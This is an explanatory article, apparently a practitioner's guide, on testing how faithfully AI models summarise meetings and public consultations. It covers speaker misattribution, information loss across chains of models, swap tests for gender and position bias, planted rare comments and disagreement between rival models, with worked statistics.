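| Wrong linking | Shah asked for the parking bay to open before nine |
| Changed meaning | Shah demanded early deliveries |
| Invented remark | Reed also complained about noise |
| Outside explanation | Reed wanted to keep the bay to comply with equality law |
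| Missed detail | Shah asked the council to let lorries in |

Viewpoint distortion repeats a speaker's claim as an established fact, which is easy to overlook because the claim may be true. If Shah was wrong about the traffic, the minutes are wrong too. Ramnath and colleagues treat it as a matter of judgement, acceptable in casual settings and a problem when more is at stake. They found it in 20.8% of their 192 summaries.

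The annotators found no assumptions about identity, probably because the speakers in this collection were just "Human" and "Assistant". They found an invention or distortion at the level of speakers and turns in 24% of the summaries. Since none of these were identity errors, they must all have been misattributions or turns in the wrong order, so misattribution affected at most 24% of the summaries. That upper limit is still high for conversations between one person and a machine. Newer models have overtaken the summariser, Llama 3.3 70B, but a meeting with eight people gives a model many more chances to confuse the speakers.

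The missed turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation, as in the parliamentary debates. Invented remarks and outside explanations tended to come at the end of the summary, often because the model finished with a comment of its own. A human reviewer with little time could start by looking for omissions from the middle of the transcript and additions at the end of the summary.

Automated judges were moderately good at spotting misattribution. Their balanced accuracy for whole summaries ranged from 59% for Qwen2.5-32B to 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 at 71%. If 15 of 100 summaries contained a misattribution, and a judge was right 73% of the time both about those and about the rest, it would catch about 11 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 85. About two-thirds of its warnings would be false. All the judges were worse at detecting changed meaning, and none exceeded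 55%.

### Tests of meeting assistants

Companies that sell meeting assistants published evaluations in 2026, but these aren't independent tests of their products. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and their co-authors all work at Microsoft, whose Copilot answers questions about meetings. Their paper, *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), tested three OpenAI models, not Copilot itself, on transcripts of 20 design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions.

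One model chose which kinds of question to try and shifted towards those that had already caused failures. A second model wrote questions that a participant might naturally ask. A judge then graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing what weakness each question was meant to expose. An answer failed if it scored 3 or less for either faithfulness or completeness.

GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%. Speaker misattribution accounted for 16.0% of all failures, behind overconfident paraphrases and unjustified quantities, and was more common in weaker models. Since the average failure rate was about 10%, misattribution was the main fault in roughly 1.6% of all answers, or one in 60. Ordinary users should see fewer misattributions, because the search concentrated on difficult questions. In a comparison on five transcripts, the search found 2.5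 times as many failures as random selection did. The models worked from finished transcripts, so any speech recognition errors in a live product would add to these failures.

Formal meetings were easier. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 3.4% of questions about parliamentary sessions and 7.0% of those about design meetings, where people change the subject quickly. But 41% of the parliamentary failures were severe, compared with 22% of the design ones. Error-free results on council debates would therefore be weak evidence of how well an assistant handles an informal discussion among ten residents.

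Cisco's *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026), by the team behind its Webex meeting software, compares three OpenAI models on 114 meetings, including city council meetings and White House press briefings. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest average accuracy, 0.583, but the differences in accuracy between the models were not statistically significant. GPT-5.1 was clearly ahead on completeness, at 0.886. A buyer can't tell from a single accuracy score how many of the errors attribute a statement to the wrong person. An independent tester could count these errors by recording a scripted meeting, running it through several products and checking every statement they attribute to a named person against the script.

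### Correcting names during the meeting

People in a meeting can often spot a misattribution at once. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets them correct it during the meeting. Each person records a few seconds of speech at the start, and the software compares what it hears later with these samples. After every ten segments of speech, a model displays a short summary of who said what. A participant who notices a mistake can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa". A model then finds the sentence in the transcript, changes the name and saves that stretch of audio as another sample of Rosa's voice.

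Many of the errors start with how the software cuts up the recording. It looks for pauses, so when people reply to each other quickly, several turns can end up in one segment under one name. He and colleagues therefore added a step that splits a segment where the voice seems to change. They tested the system on 16 recorded meetings, about nine hours in all, and measured how much of the speech the software credited to the wrong person:

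| Version | Speaker error |
|---|---|
| Standard software | 22.05% |
| With splitting | 17.33% |
| With splitting and corrections to the transcript | 17.67% |
| With splitting and new voice samples from the corrections | 12.55% |
| With all three | 10.43% |

Correcting the transcript did not help without the new voice samples. In the full version, each speaker made only about three corrections per meeting, too few to repair much of a transcript directly. Training the software to recognise each voice helped more. Giving it one extra, accurately labelled sample per speaker at the start reduced the error to 12.96%, so an organiser could get much of the improvement without interrupting anyone.

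GPT-4o stood in for human participants in this test by comparing the summaries with the true transcript. A manual check on eight other meetings found that 78.9% of its corrections were right. Real people may notice fewer errors while holding a conversation, though they know better than any model what they said.

In a pilot, three of the researchers used a simpler prototype in three meetings. They made 13 corrections, and the software detected nine. A typical correction took 18.5 seconds, and corrections took up 7.8% of the meeting time in total. The software had trouble recognising non-English names, so the people it misidentified could find it harder to correct the mistake.

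The short summaries worked well for spotting mistakes. In the simulation, they led to slightly better results than showing the last ten segments in full, with about a quarter as many words to read. But He and colleagues found that even strong models sometimes misreport a correct transcript. If the transcript rightly credits Shah with a remark and the summary gives it to Reed, a participant's objection may prompt the system to change a correct record. The system should therefore check the transcript before it changes a name, and keep the audio so that someone can settle any dispute later.

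## What happens when messages pass through several models

Summarizing a transcript made by speech recognition is already a chain of two steps, and mistakes in the transcript carry over into the summary. Some chains are longer. In Canada's AI consultation, staff worked from themes that models had sorted, and an official might then ask another model to shorten the report. Even if each version is a fair account of the one before it, the last could be a poor account of what people said.

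Researchers study how messages change through repeated retelling by using transmission chains, in which each participant receives only the previous participant's version, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932 with human participants. Acerbi and Stubbersfield applied it to language models in 2023 and found that the models favoured some of the same content as people, including threats and gender stereotypes.

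Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps and measured properties such as how positive or difficult the text was. They fitted a straight line to the results:

value at the end = *a* + *s* × value at the start

The differences between the original texts survive in full if *s* is 1, while all texts end up at the same value if it is 0. Instructions that left the model more freedom, such as "take inspiration from this text", produced stronger convergence than instructions to rephrase. The final texts often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing only a single step would have missed part of the change.

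### A news article after 100 handovers

The most detailed study of what survives is *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026). Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries, gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told the model to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received the result and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They repeated the whole chain 100 times.

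They tracked 26 details, of which an average of 8.8 survived (34%). Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Some kinds of detail lasted much longer than others. The half-life here is the number of steps it took for half the details of that kind to disappear:

| Half-life | Kinds of detail |
|---|---|
| 1 step | Hedges, and claims such as a councillor's view that the timeline was unrealistic |
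| Up to 3 steps | Percentages, quotations, durations |
| 7 to 57 steps | People's names, dates, the council's vote |
| Over 100 steps | The city, the organisation, the cost, quantities |

This order of loss is close to the worst possible for relaying public opinion. The tracked claims were the views of the three people in the article, and they were lost first, while the name of the city survived every time. Because the half-life is one step, even a single model asked for the important parts may drop half the opinions and hedges.

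### Why the loss levels off

If chance alone decided what disappeared, the losses would keep accumulating. Suppose each detail had a 90% chance of surviving each step. After five steps, 0.9⁵ = 59% would remain, and after 100 steps almost nothing would. A higher survival rate can match the final result, but then the early losses are much too small:

| Assumption | Details left after 5 steps | After 20 | After 100 |
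|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 survive each step with 90% probability | 15.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| All 26 survive each step with 98.9% probability | 24.6 | 20.8 | 8.6 |
| Nine survive with 99.9% probability, 17 with 80% | 14.5 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| Observed | – | about 9 | 8.8 |

The third row fits much better because it has a small group of details that last and a larger group that disappears quickly. The plateau therefore suggests that the model selectively keeps particular content. On its own, the plateau could also mean that a 50-word text leaves the model little to cut, but that wouldn't explain why the same kinds of detail survived in separate runs.

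Models' habits of wording may also contribute. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to end up alternating between two versions, so that each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier. This happened even when the researchers switched between models or prompts. A text that has stopped changing is therefore not necessarily faithful, since the model may just have reached wording it tends to repeat.

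### Details that survive with a different meaning

The count of surviving details probably overstates how accurately they were transmitted. In the original article, Councilman Robert Tran warns of cost overruns and points to an earlier parks project that went 40% over budget. In one version from the end of a chain, this becomes "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" on the libraries. That version applies the figure to a different project and omits Tran, so an opponent's warning becomes a fact about the plan. It also dates the start of the work to January 2024, although the article gave no year.

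Chains of models can alter and add details as well as delete them. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the library article that the chains delete information without replacing it, but another of their experiments shows otherwise. In the original message, somebody announces a move to Seattle and gives 15 March as their last day in the old job. In one relayed version, 15 March is the start date of the new job, and the person is looking for a home near the light railway, which the original never mentioned. A tester who only checks which details survive would miss both the change and the addition.

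### Moderate certainty and arguments without people

Ghafouri and Ferrara used the same instruction to study how certain a text sounds. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to extremely confident, with scores from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, all ten scored around 4.4. The gap between the five more tentative texts and the five more confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25. In a consultation, a resident who is sure about a street closure and one who can't decide would sound much the same.

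A text about data privacy began with three viewpoints, each presented as something people believe. The final versions contained an average of 0.91 viewpoints and had shifted towards describing the issue as a set of factors to balance. A viewpoint was counted only if at least two of its keywords appeared, so the count may have missed some that survived in other words. It is clearer that the texts stopped attributing views to people. For example, one final version lists three "trade-offs" without indicating that anyone favours one side.

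When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, the two stronger ones kept 25% of their key terms on average and the two weaker ones kept 14%. Arguments for and against the policy did about equally well. When each argument had its own text, the strong ones had little or no advantage. For example, the environmental case for denser housing kept 34% of its key terms on its own but 14% alongside the other arguments. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this as preserving the arguments that people find compelling, but they classified the arguments using earlier research on public opinion and a language model's ratings, not people's ratings of these texts. By that standard, a minority's unfamiliar argument might look weak even if a council needs to know about it.

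An automated judge still recognised anger, anxiety and joy in at least 89% of the final texts, but hope in only 32% and disgust in 4%. It classified most of the originally disgusted posts as hopeful. The judge had to choose one of five emotions and could not answer "none", so some of the posts it labelled hopeful may have been neutral, such as a flat announcement of a new job.

### More credible, but less informative

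In a further set of experiments, each with about 200 participants, people read either an original text or a version from the end of a chain. For the library article, readers of the original answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. The relayed version omitted the number of new jobs and the councillor who objected, and almost none of its readers correctly answered the two questions about them. On the other two questions, 78% and 88% of its readers were correct. They therefore learned less mainly because the relayed version contained less information. They also seemed to notice this, since they gave it a lower rating for containing enough information to form an opinion.

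The finding that relayed text is more credible comes from the sweetener texts, not the library article. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a tentative text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a confident one. But the originals were so strange that almost any calm rewrite would have been more believable. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called their benefits "an irrefutable fact".

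The models also added a source to the tentative text. The original mentioned "scattered observations" that hinted at a small effect on weight, whereas the relayed version cites "recent research" that casts doubt on the benefits. Readers may have trusted the relayed version more partly because of this added source.

Relaying made some impressions worse. People found the relayed personal posts less genuine, and their rating of how fairly a text on controversial campus speakers treated both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of seven. The relayed version of that text named all four arguments but gave no reasons for any of them. These results suggest that polished summaries can hide omissions, but they don't establish that chains of models generally make text more persuasive.

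### Translation, accuracy and stronger models

Asking a model for the important parts encourages it to leave things out, whereas a translation should preserve everything. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back, for up to 100 rounds. In one chain through Thai, a report that a lorry driver had to pay a fine after slabs fell on a passing car became a report that a small car received $50,000 in compensation.

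Chains through French lost much less of the original than chains through Thai. In the most complicated chains, which used two models and four other languages, only 5.4% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, and 4% after 100. The loss levelled off in these chains too, but only because so few matching claims were left.

Mixing models did not always make the results worse. With Thai, a pair of models did better than the weaker model alone but worse than the stronger one alone. Stricter instructions and less random output both helped.

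Telling models to be accurate can also hide a tendency to distort messages. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that simulate human societies with language models, reproduced a telephone game with 15 agents. The original prompt had told each agent to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the messages' similarity to the original message fell significantly faster, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from the result when agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible.

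The last comparison deserves little weight because it relied on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and on embedding similarity, which can miss a reversal of stance. In the audit, the accuracy instruction counts as a flaw because the aim is to test whether models naturally behave like people. A council testing its own system has a different aim, so if the system includes that instruction, the test should too. A second test without it would show how much the system depends on the instruction. Such instructions can also backfire, as Peters and Chin-Yee found with medical summaries.

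A chain can preserve almost all the information in a message if the model is capable and the task is suitable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs containing 12 facts and told models to pass on everything. After six handovers, DeepSeek-v4-flash had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format, and 100% when the prompt asked for ordinary prose with every name and number intact. A much smaller Qwen model kept between 61% and 82%.

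The facts were things like names, deadlines and quantities, several of which also survived well in the library article. The briefs contained no hesitant opinions and didn't have to be shortened. Zeng's result shows that passing through several models does not in itself ruin a message, but a model summarizing a consultation can't follow the instruction that made this possible, because it has to leave out most of the words.

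### From 100 identical steps to a real pipeline

A council is unlikely to summarise its consultation 100 times. A more realistic system might have two to five steps, each with a different job, such as sorting comments, summarising each theme, combining the themes and shortening the result. The first few steps of the long chains are therefore the most relevant, and Ghafouri and Ferrara also found the most damage there. Their 100 runs show fairly well how much the model's output varies on one article, but not how much the results would vary with other articles, models or prompts.

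A message could lose more when each model does a different task than when they all do the same one. If every model is told to pick out the important parts, each will probably keep most of what the previous one selected. But a model that sorts comments by theme may drop who said what, and one that shortens the report may drop people's reasons, so each step removes something the others had kept. Zeng cites research in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work, and attributes such drops to stages that transform the content.

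Real systems also have an advantage over transmission chains, because a later step can go back to the original comments. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a final model to present the library story to a human reader, the number of surviving details barely changed, from 8.7 to 8.8, because that model had never seen the article. Extra steps can also improve a relay. For example, summarising each speech separately made some summaries of parliamentary debates more even.

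Checking only at the end is risky. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) studied a sequence of four agents that researched, analysed, wrote and reviewed. The chance that an invented statement escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first boundary to 89.3% at the last. By then, the statement may have become part of an otherwise coherent report.

### Saving each version

To find out where a fault began, a tester needs every intermediate text. Standard agent systems don't check whether the receiver has understood what the sender meant, as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so the tester has to build that check. Suppose a council's system processes the ten comments on the street closure in four steps, with these invented results:

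| Point | Sorted by theme | Theme summaries | Combined report | Short version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six support the closure | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Two oppose it outright | Kept | Kept | "Some concerns" | Missing |
| One would accept it with early deliveries | Kept | "Deliveries" | "Deliveries" | Missing |
| One wants a disabled parking bay | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| A phased start would help | – | – | Added | Kept |

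The sorting step omitted the parking bay, perhaps because it fitted no theme. The theme summaries dropped the condition about deliveries, and the combined report softened the opposition and added the phased start. If the council saw only the short version, it might blame the last model for all of these errors. A better prompt for the last step could not restore the parking bay unless that step also had access to the comments.

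The tester should compare each output with its own input to find the step that caused a change, and with the original comments to see how much has changed overall. The first comparison alone isn't enough, because a model can faithfully repeat an error. When Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. The same two comparisons work for stance if the tester records each person's position before and after every step.

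With larger numbers, a survival rate for each step is useful:

survival rate = tracked points in the output ÷ tracked points in the input

When Zeng's small model wrote prose under precise instructions, it kept 96.2% of the facts at the first handover but only 81.7% by the sixth. When it filled in a fixed template, it kept 80% at first and about 75% by the end. The final scores are fairly close, but the model lost facts mainly at the first handover with the template and mainly later with prose. Zeng suggests using a stronger model to fill in the template and smaller ones to pass it on, though nobody has tested that combination.

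Besides the texts, the tester should save each step's prompt, model version and settings, and a record of which comments each statement came from. The tester can then rerun one step several times from the same input. If the output leaves out the parking bay every time, the step needs changing, but if it does so only once in ten runs, the original omission may have been chance.

The record should include the last rewrite for human readers, even if it looks like a formality. In the emotion experiments, 96% of the anxious posts still came across as anxious after 100 handovers between models. When Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked the model to share the message with a human reader, that single step reduced the figure to 27%.

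## Controlled comparisons: swapped details, known mixtures and rival models

A saved record shows which step changed a summary, but people still have to decide whether the change was a fault, and they disagree about what a good summary contains. Three kinds of audit avoid much of that disagreement because they don't need a perfect summary to compare against. In a swap test, the tester changes one detail of the record, such as a speaker's gender, and checks whether the summary changes too. In a known-mixture test, the tester builds the record and so knows how many people hold each view. In a rival-model test, several models read the same record and the tester looks at where they differ.

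### Changing one detail

In the European Parliament study, some models covered left-of-centre speakers better, but those speakers may have given speeches that were easier to summarise. A swap test could settle this by labelling the same speech with a left-wing party and then a right-wing one. If the summaries differed consistently, the label would have to be the cause.

*Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) shows that a bias test without swaps can mislead. In one standard collection of news articles, 62% of the gendered words were male, and men appeared more in sports stories and women in family ones. Steen and Markert ran several simple programs on these articles, including one that picked sentences at random and a deliberately sexist one that picked the sentences with the most male words from sports stories and the most female words from family stories. Measured against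 an equal split between men and women, the random program scored 0.15 for bias and the sexist one only 0.02. Adjusting for the share of men in the articles ranked those two correctly, but a program that merely wrote longer summaries of sports stories then scored as more biased than the sexist one.

They therefore took 683 news articles and changed only first names, pronouns and titles, so that half the people in each article read as men and half as women. They made 20 versions of each article with different people in each half, or 13,660 in all, and had seven models summarise them. Their score compares the odds that a summary mentions a man with the odds that it mentions a woman:

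inclusion bias = (odds for the favoured gender ÷ odds for the other) − 1

If summaries mention 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the score is 0.5. The seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.04. To confirm that the test could detect bias, Steen and Markert told one model to focus on the women in the text, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71.

Of the people the models invented, however, 81% to 94% of those with an identifiable gender were men. Many were public figures from the period of the articles, such as Mikhail Gorbachev, so the models were partly reproducing the news of the time.

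Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, found a bias in what a model selected. Rickman took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London council's care records and had Llama 3 rewrite each as if it were about someone of the other gender. Four small or older models then summarised both versions at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries. Llama 3's own summaries showed no significant gender differences, but those by Google's Gemma did:

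| Word or theme in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects Gemma's tendency to open women's summaries with phrases such as "The text describes". In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". Rickman found only 18 invented diagnoses in all the summaries, so the differences came mainly from omissions. A 5% difference in physical health terms is small, but a care manager who reads about a man's "complex medical history" and a woman's "medical history" could conclude that he needs help sooner.

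Llama 3's clean result should be treated with some caution, because the model had also tidied the records before swapping them and may summarise its own prose more consistently. Rickman checked the measuring tools and dropped a sentiment-scoring program because it gave different scores to records that differed only in gender. Any swap test that relies on an automated judge needs the same check.

The order of the comments is even easier to swap. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, used 25 sets of 90 tweets, with 30 tweets in each of three American dialects. They scored each summary's similarity to each dialect's tweets and took the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With the tweets shuffled, the average gap across seven models was 0.04. With each dialect's tweets kept together, it was 0.09 to 0.14,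 depending on which dialect came first, and the first dialect usually scored highest. The effect was strong in some older models, but Claude 3 Opus had a gap of about 0.05 in every order and always scored highest for the same dialect. Shuffling would therefore not reduce Claude's gap, which must have some other cause, possibly the similarity score itself.

Swap tests detect only unequal treatment, so a model that omits the request for a disabled parking bay still passes if it does so for both Mr Smith and Mrs Smith. Steen and Markert also warn that bias may be greater when a model has to choose among many documents, as it does in a consultation.

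### Telling bias from chance

Models often produce different summaries from identical input, so a single pair of summaries proves little. Suppose a model mentions the delivery condition in 60% of its summaries, whether a man or a woman asked for it. If a tester runs the model once with a man's name and once with a woman's, the chance that only one summary mentions the condition is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, even though the name has no effect.

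The tester therefore needs many pairs, and should analyse them as pairs. Suppose 100 records, each in two versions, give these results:

| Does the summary mention the request? | Pairs |
|---|---|
| In both versions | 50 |
| In neither version | 30 |
| Only in the man's version | 15 |
| Only in the woman's version | 5 |

The name made no difference in the first 80 pairs, so they provide no evidence about bias either way. If the model had no bias, each of the other 20 pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. A tester who ignored the pairing would compare 65 mentions in 100 with 55 in 100, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. Pairing removes the variation caused by some requests being easier to summarise than others.

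Testing many details raises the risk of false alarms. If a tester compares 100 words at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to differ by chance. Rickman adjusted for this and counted a word as different only if it also passed a second test that allowed for differences between the records.

Repeating the same record many times is not a substitute for using more records. For the average difference between two versions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

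standard error = √((B + 2W ÷ r) ÷ n)

Here *n* is the number of records, *r* is the number of runs per version, W is the variation between runs, and B is how much the true difference varies from record to record. More runs reduce only the part that depends on W. In the example above, W is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If B is 0.04, the results are:

| Records | Runs per version | Total summaries | Standard error |
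|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 10.2 points |
| 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 4.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.0 points |

The last row of the table has the same scale as a published swap test of medical diagnoses. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* gave GPT-4o 10,000 prompts based on 50 patients' notes. Under the table's assumptions, using 500 records with one run each would be almost as precise and require a tenth as many prompts.

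Steen and Markert's results show the same problem. One model's bias towards inventing men was 0.38, on a scale where 0 is an equal split and 0.5 means every invented person is male. The 95% interval was 0.35 to 0.40 when they accounted only for which people they had made male or female, but 0.14 to 0.50 when they accounted for the choice of articles. A council with only one consultation can use repeated runs to learn how a model treats that consultation, but not how it will treat the next one.

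### Comments in known proportions

In *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024), Huang, Fayek and Zhang mixed left-leaning and right-leaning tweets in fixed proportions and checked whether the summaries kept them. A model split each summary into single opinions, and a classifier labelled each one left or right. With two sides, their measure amounts to a subtraction, apart from its sign:

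lean = a side's share of the summary − its share of the comments

If 75% of the comments support the street closure but 90% of the opinions in the summary do, the summary leans towards supporters by 15 percentage points. This measure assumes that a summary should give each side space in proportion to its share of the comments.

The classifier was right about 92% of the time, and its mistakes can look like political bias in the summarising model. If it erred equally often on both sides, a perfect summary of a record that was 75% left-leaning would appear to be 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 71% left-leaning. With the proportions reversed, 25% would appear as 29%. These errors pull both results towards the middle, whereas a model that favoured the left would raise both figures. Testing both mixtures therefore helps to distinguish classifier error from model bias.

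Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, later tested five models, including GPT-4o, on 900 sets of 30 political tweets and 900 sets of eight product reviews. In each collection, a third of the sets were balanced and the rest were split 75:25 in one direction or the other. They also asked models to count the opinions on each side before summarizing. On one of the two collections, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's average lean, ignoring direction, from 0.31 to 0.27, but raised the smaller Llama 3 8B's from 0.28 to 0.34. Counting first seems to help only if the model can count reasonably well.

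Part of any lean may be unavoidable in a short summary. A summary with three opinions can't split them 75:25. The closest it can get is two to one, a lean of 0.08. The tester should choose proportions that a summary of that length can reproduce.

### Recovering known topics

Anthropic used a known mixture to validate Clio, a system that sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude into topics so that analysts can study them without reading them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (*Clio*, 2024) chose 20 topics and had Claude write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised the conversations, grouped similar ones and assigned each group to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and scored above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it scored 84%.

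These were good results for 2024, but the test was easier than reading a consultation. Clio received the list of correct topics for the final step, so the 94% does not show that it would have found them unaided. Claude had also written each conversation to fit a single topic. When the researchers checked 200 real conversations by hand, 96% of the summaries were accurate, and the main fault was leaving out some requests in long conversations about several topics. Consultation responses can also make several requests, as when a resident supports the closure and wants early deliveries.

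Clio also discards very small groups to protect people's privacy. That is sensible for studying how people use a chatbot, but it would remove a lone request for a disabled parking bay, so a high score on common topics doesn't show how well Clio reports rare ones.

### Planting a rare comment

A tester can check whether a model reports rare views by planting one. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) generated collections of documents in which particular insights appeared several times, then scored summaries on whether they included the insights and cited the right documents. A council could plant a single request for a parking bay among 1,000 comments and score the summary the same way. Checking the citation matters because a model might mention parking even if it missed the request, since parking often comes up in discussions of street closures. Running the same comments without the planted request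 would show how often that happens. Planting the request in five comments, and then in 20, would show how common a view has to be before the model reports it.

Success in every trial doesn't mean that the model never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

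A model that recovers the planted comment in all 30 trials could still miss one in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure. The trials should use different planted comments and different records, because 300 runs on one record establish the rate only for that record.

The same arithmetic applies to people who check a model's list of themes by reading a sample of responses. If 5% of responses mention a theme, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including it. But if there are ten such themes and they occur independently, the chance that the sample lacks at least one is about 37%, and reducing that to 5% takes about 100 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a planning model that estimates how many responses reviewers must read to be about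 95% sure that they have missed no main theme.

### Whether synthetic comments are realistic

A tester can generate thousands of synthetic comments cheaply, but they tend to be too similar. *More Is Not More* (2026) tested ways to make simulated opinions more diverse and found that raising the temperature, asking the model to consider diverse perspectives and giving it a demographic identity each added almost no diversity when used alone. If synthetic opponents of a street closure all give the same two reasons, a summary can cover their views far more easily than those of real opponents.

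Models may also avoid writing the comments that are hardest to relay. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of Clio's lower score on harmful topics to Claude's evasiveness, which made the synthetic conversations worse. The same could happen when a model is asked to write angry or offensive comments on a consultation.

Steen and Markert rejected model-written articles because these contain their own biases. They cite an earlier study by Brown and Shokri, which found that summaries of GPT-2-written documents over-represented men. Steen and Markert found almost no such bias in what their models selected from real articles. The studies used different models and measures, but the contrast is a good reason not to rely on synthetic text alone.

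Real consultations are also messier. In one set of 1,260 comments on a US food regulation, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign letters, and some attachments were unreadable scans. The best compromise is probably to mix real comments in known proportions, as Huang, Fayek and Zhang did, and have people write the few comments that the tester plants. For minority views, a tester can ask real participants whether they think most people disagree with them, as Zhu and colleagues did.

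### Several models reading the same comments

Those 1,260 comments come from a rival-model test. They concern a proposed rule on which foods shops must stock if they accept SNAP, the US food benefit. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models decide whether each comment supported the rule and name its main argument in one or two words. They tried five wordings of the prompt and compared the stances with their own classification of 150 comments. They then repeated the task with a rubric of 17 arguments that experts had drawn up for the same consultation:

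| Model | Stance accuracy | Number of themes, average (range) | Theme accuracy with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 (196–288) | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 (204–274) | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 (122–190) | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 (122–145) | 41% |

The models are almost equally good at identifying stance, with the best and worst only about four comments apart in 150. They differ much more in how they group arguments into themes, which determines the list an official sees. Mistral did best on stance and worst on themes, so a council that chose a model by stance accuracy alone could choose badly.

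Najera and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. That is probably right for the vocabulary of the themes, but the ranges in the table are wide. GPT-5.4 produced 196 themes with one prompt and 288 with another. Each model ran only once with each wording, so some of that difference may be variation between runs.

### How much the models really disagreed

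To compare vocabularies, the researchers used Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = labels in both lists ÷ distinct labels in either list

If one model's labels are "food access" and "cost", and another's are "access to food" and "cost", the similarity is only 1/3, although the lists mean the same thing. The similarity between different models' labels averaged 0.03. But it averaged only 0.13 when the same model was given two wordings of the prompt, so the measure mostly reflects the choice of words.

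The comparison of individual comments has a similar weakness. The researchers took each model's most frequent theme for each comment and counted the different answers:

| The four models' answers | Free choice of themes | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Same stance, two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Same stance, three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Different stances | 6.3% | 8.7% |

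One of the comments in the 78.3% received labels such as "Reduced Access", "Access Exception", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". All four models classified it as opposing the rule, and an official would probably treat these labels as one concern about access. The campaign letters may also distort the percentages, because a widely copied letter counts many times.

Najera and colleagues argue that the rubric suppresses disagreement without resolving it. With only 17 arguments to choose from, the models were bound to agree more often. But they could choose only one argument per comment, and some of the options overlap, such as "Food access" and "Access to Healthy Food". Two models that understood a comment equally well might therefore have chosen different arguments. Letting them list every argument a comment makes would be a better test.

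People also differ on such tasks. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), pairs of reviewers could assign several themes to each response, and they chose identical sets for 65% of responses. A rival-model test needs a human baseline like this to show whether the models disagree too much.

### What people add after seeing the models' answers

Najera and colleagues also had the four models and one person label 40 comments separately, then revise their labels after seeing the models' answers. Ten comments came from each row of the table above, based on the rubric results. GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine labels, Llama and Mistral 17 each, and the person 21. Twelve of the person's 21 new labels matched an idea that a model had already suggested.

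Some changes were clear improvements. For a comment about families who can't afford healthy food, the person had first written that the rule would improve the health of less affluent people. The person saw from a quotation one model had picked out that this was too narrow, and changed the label to refer to the whole population. None of the models used that description in either round.

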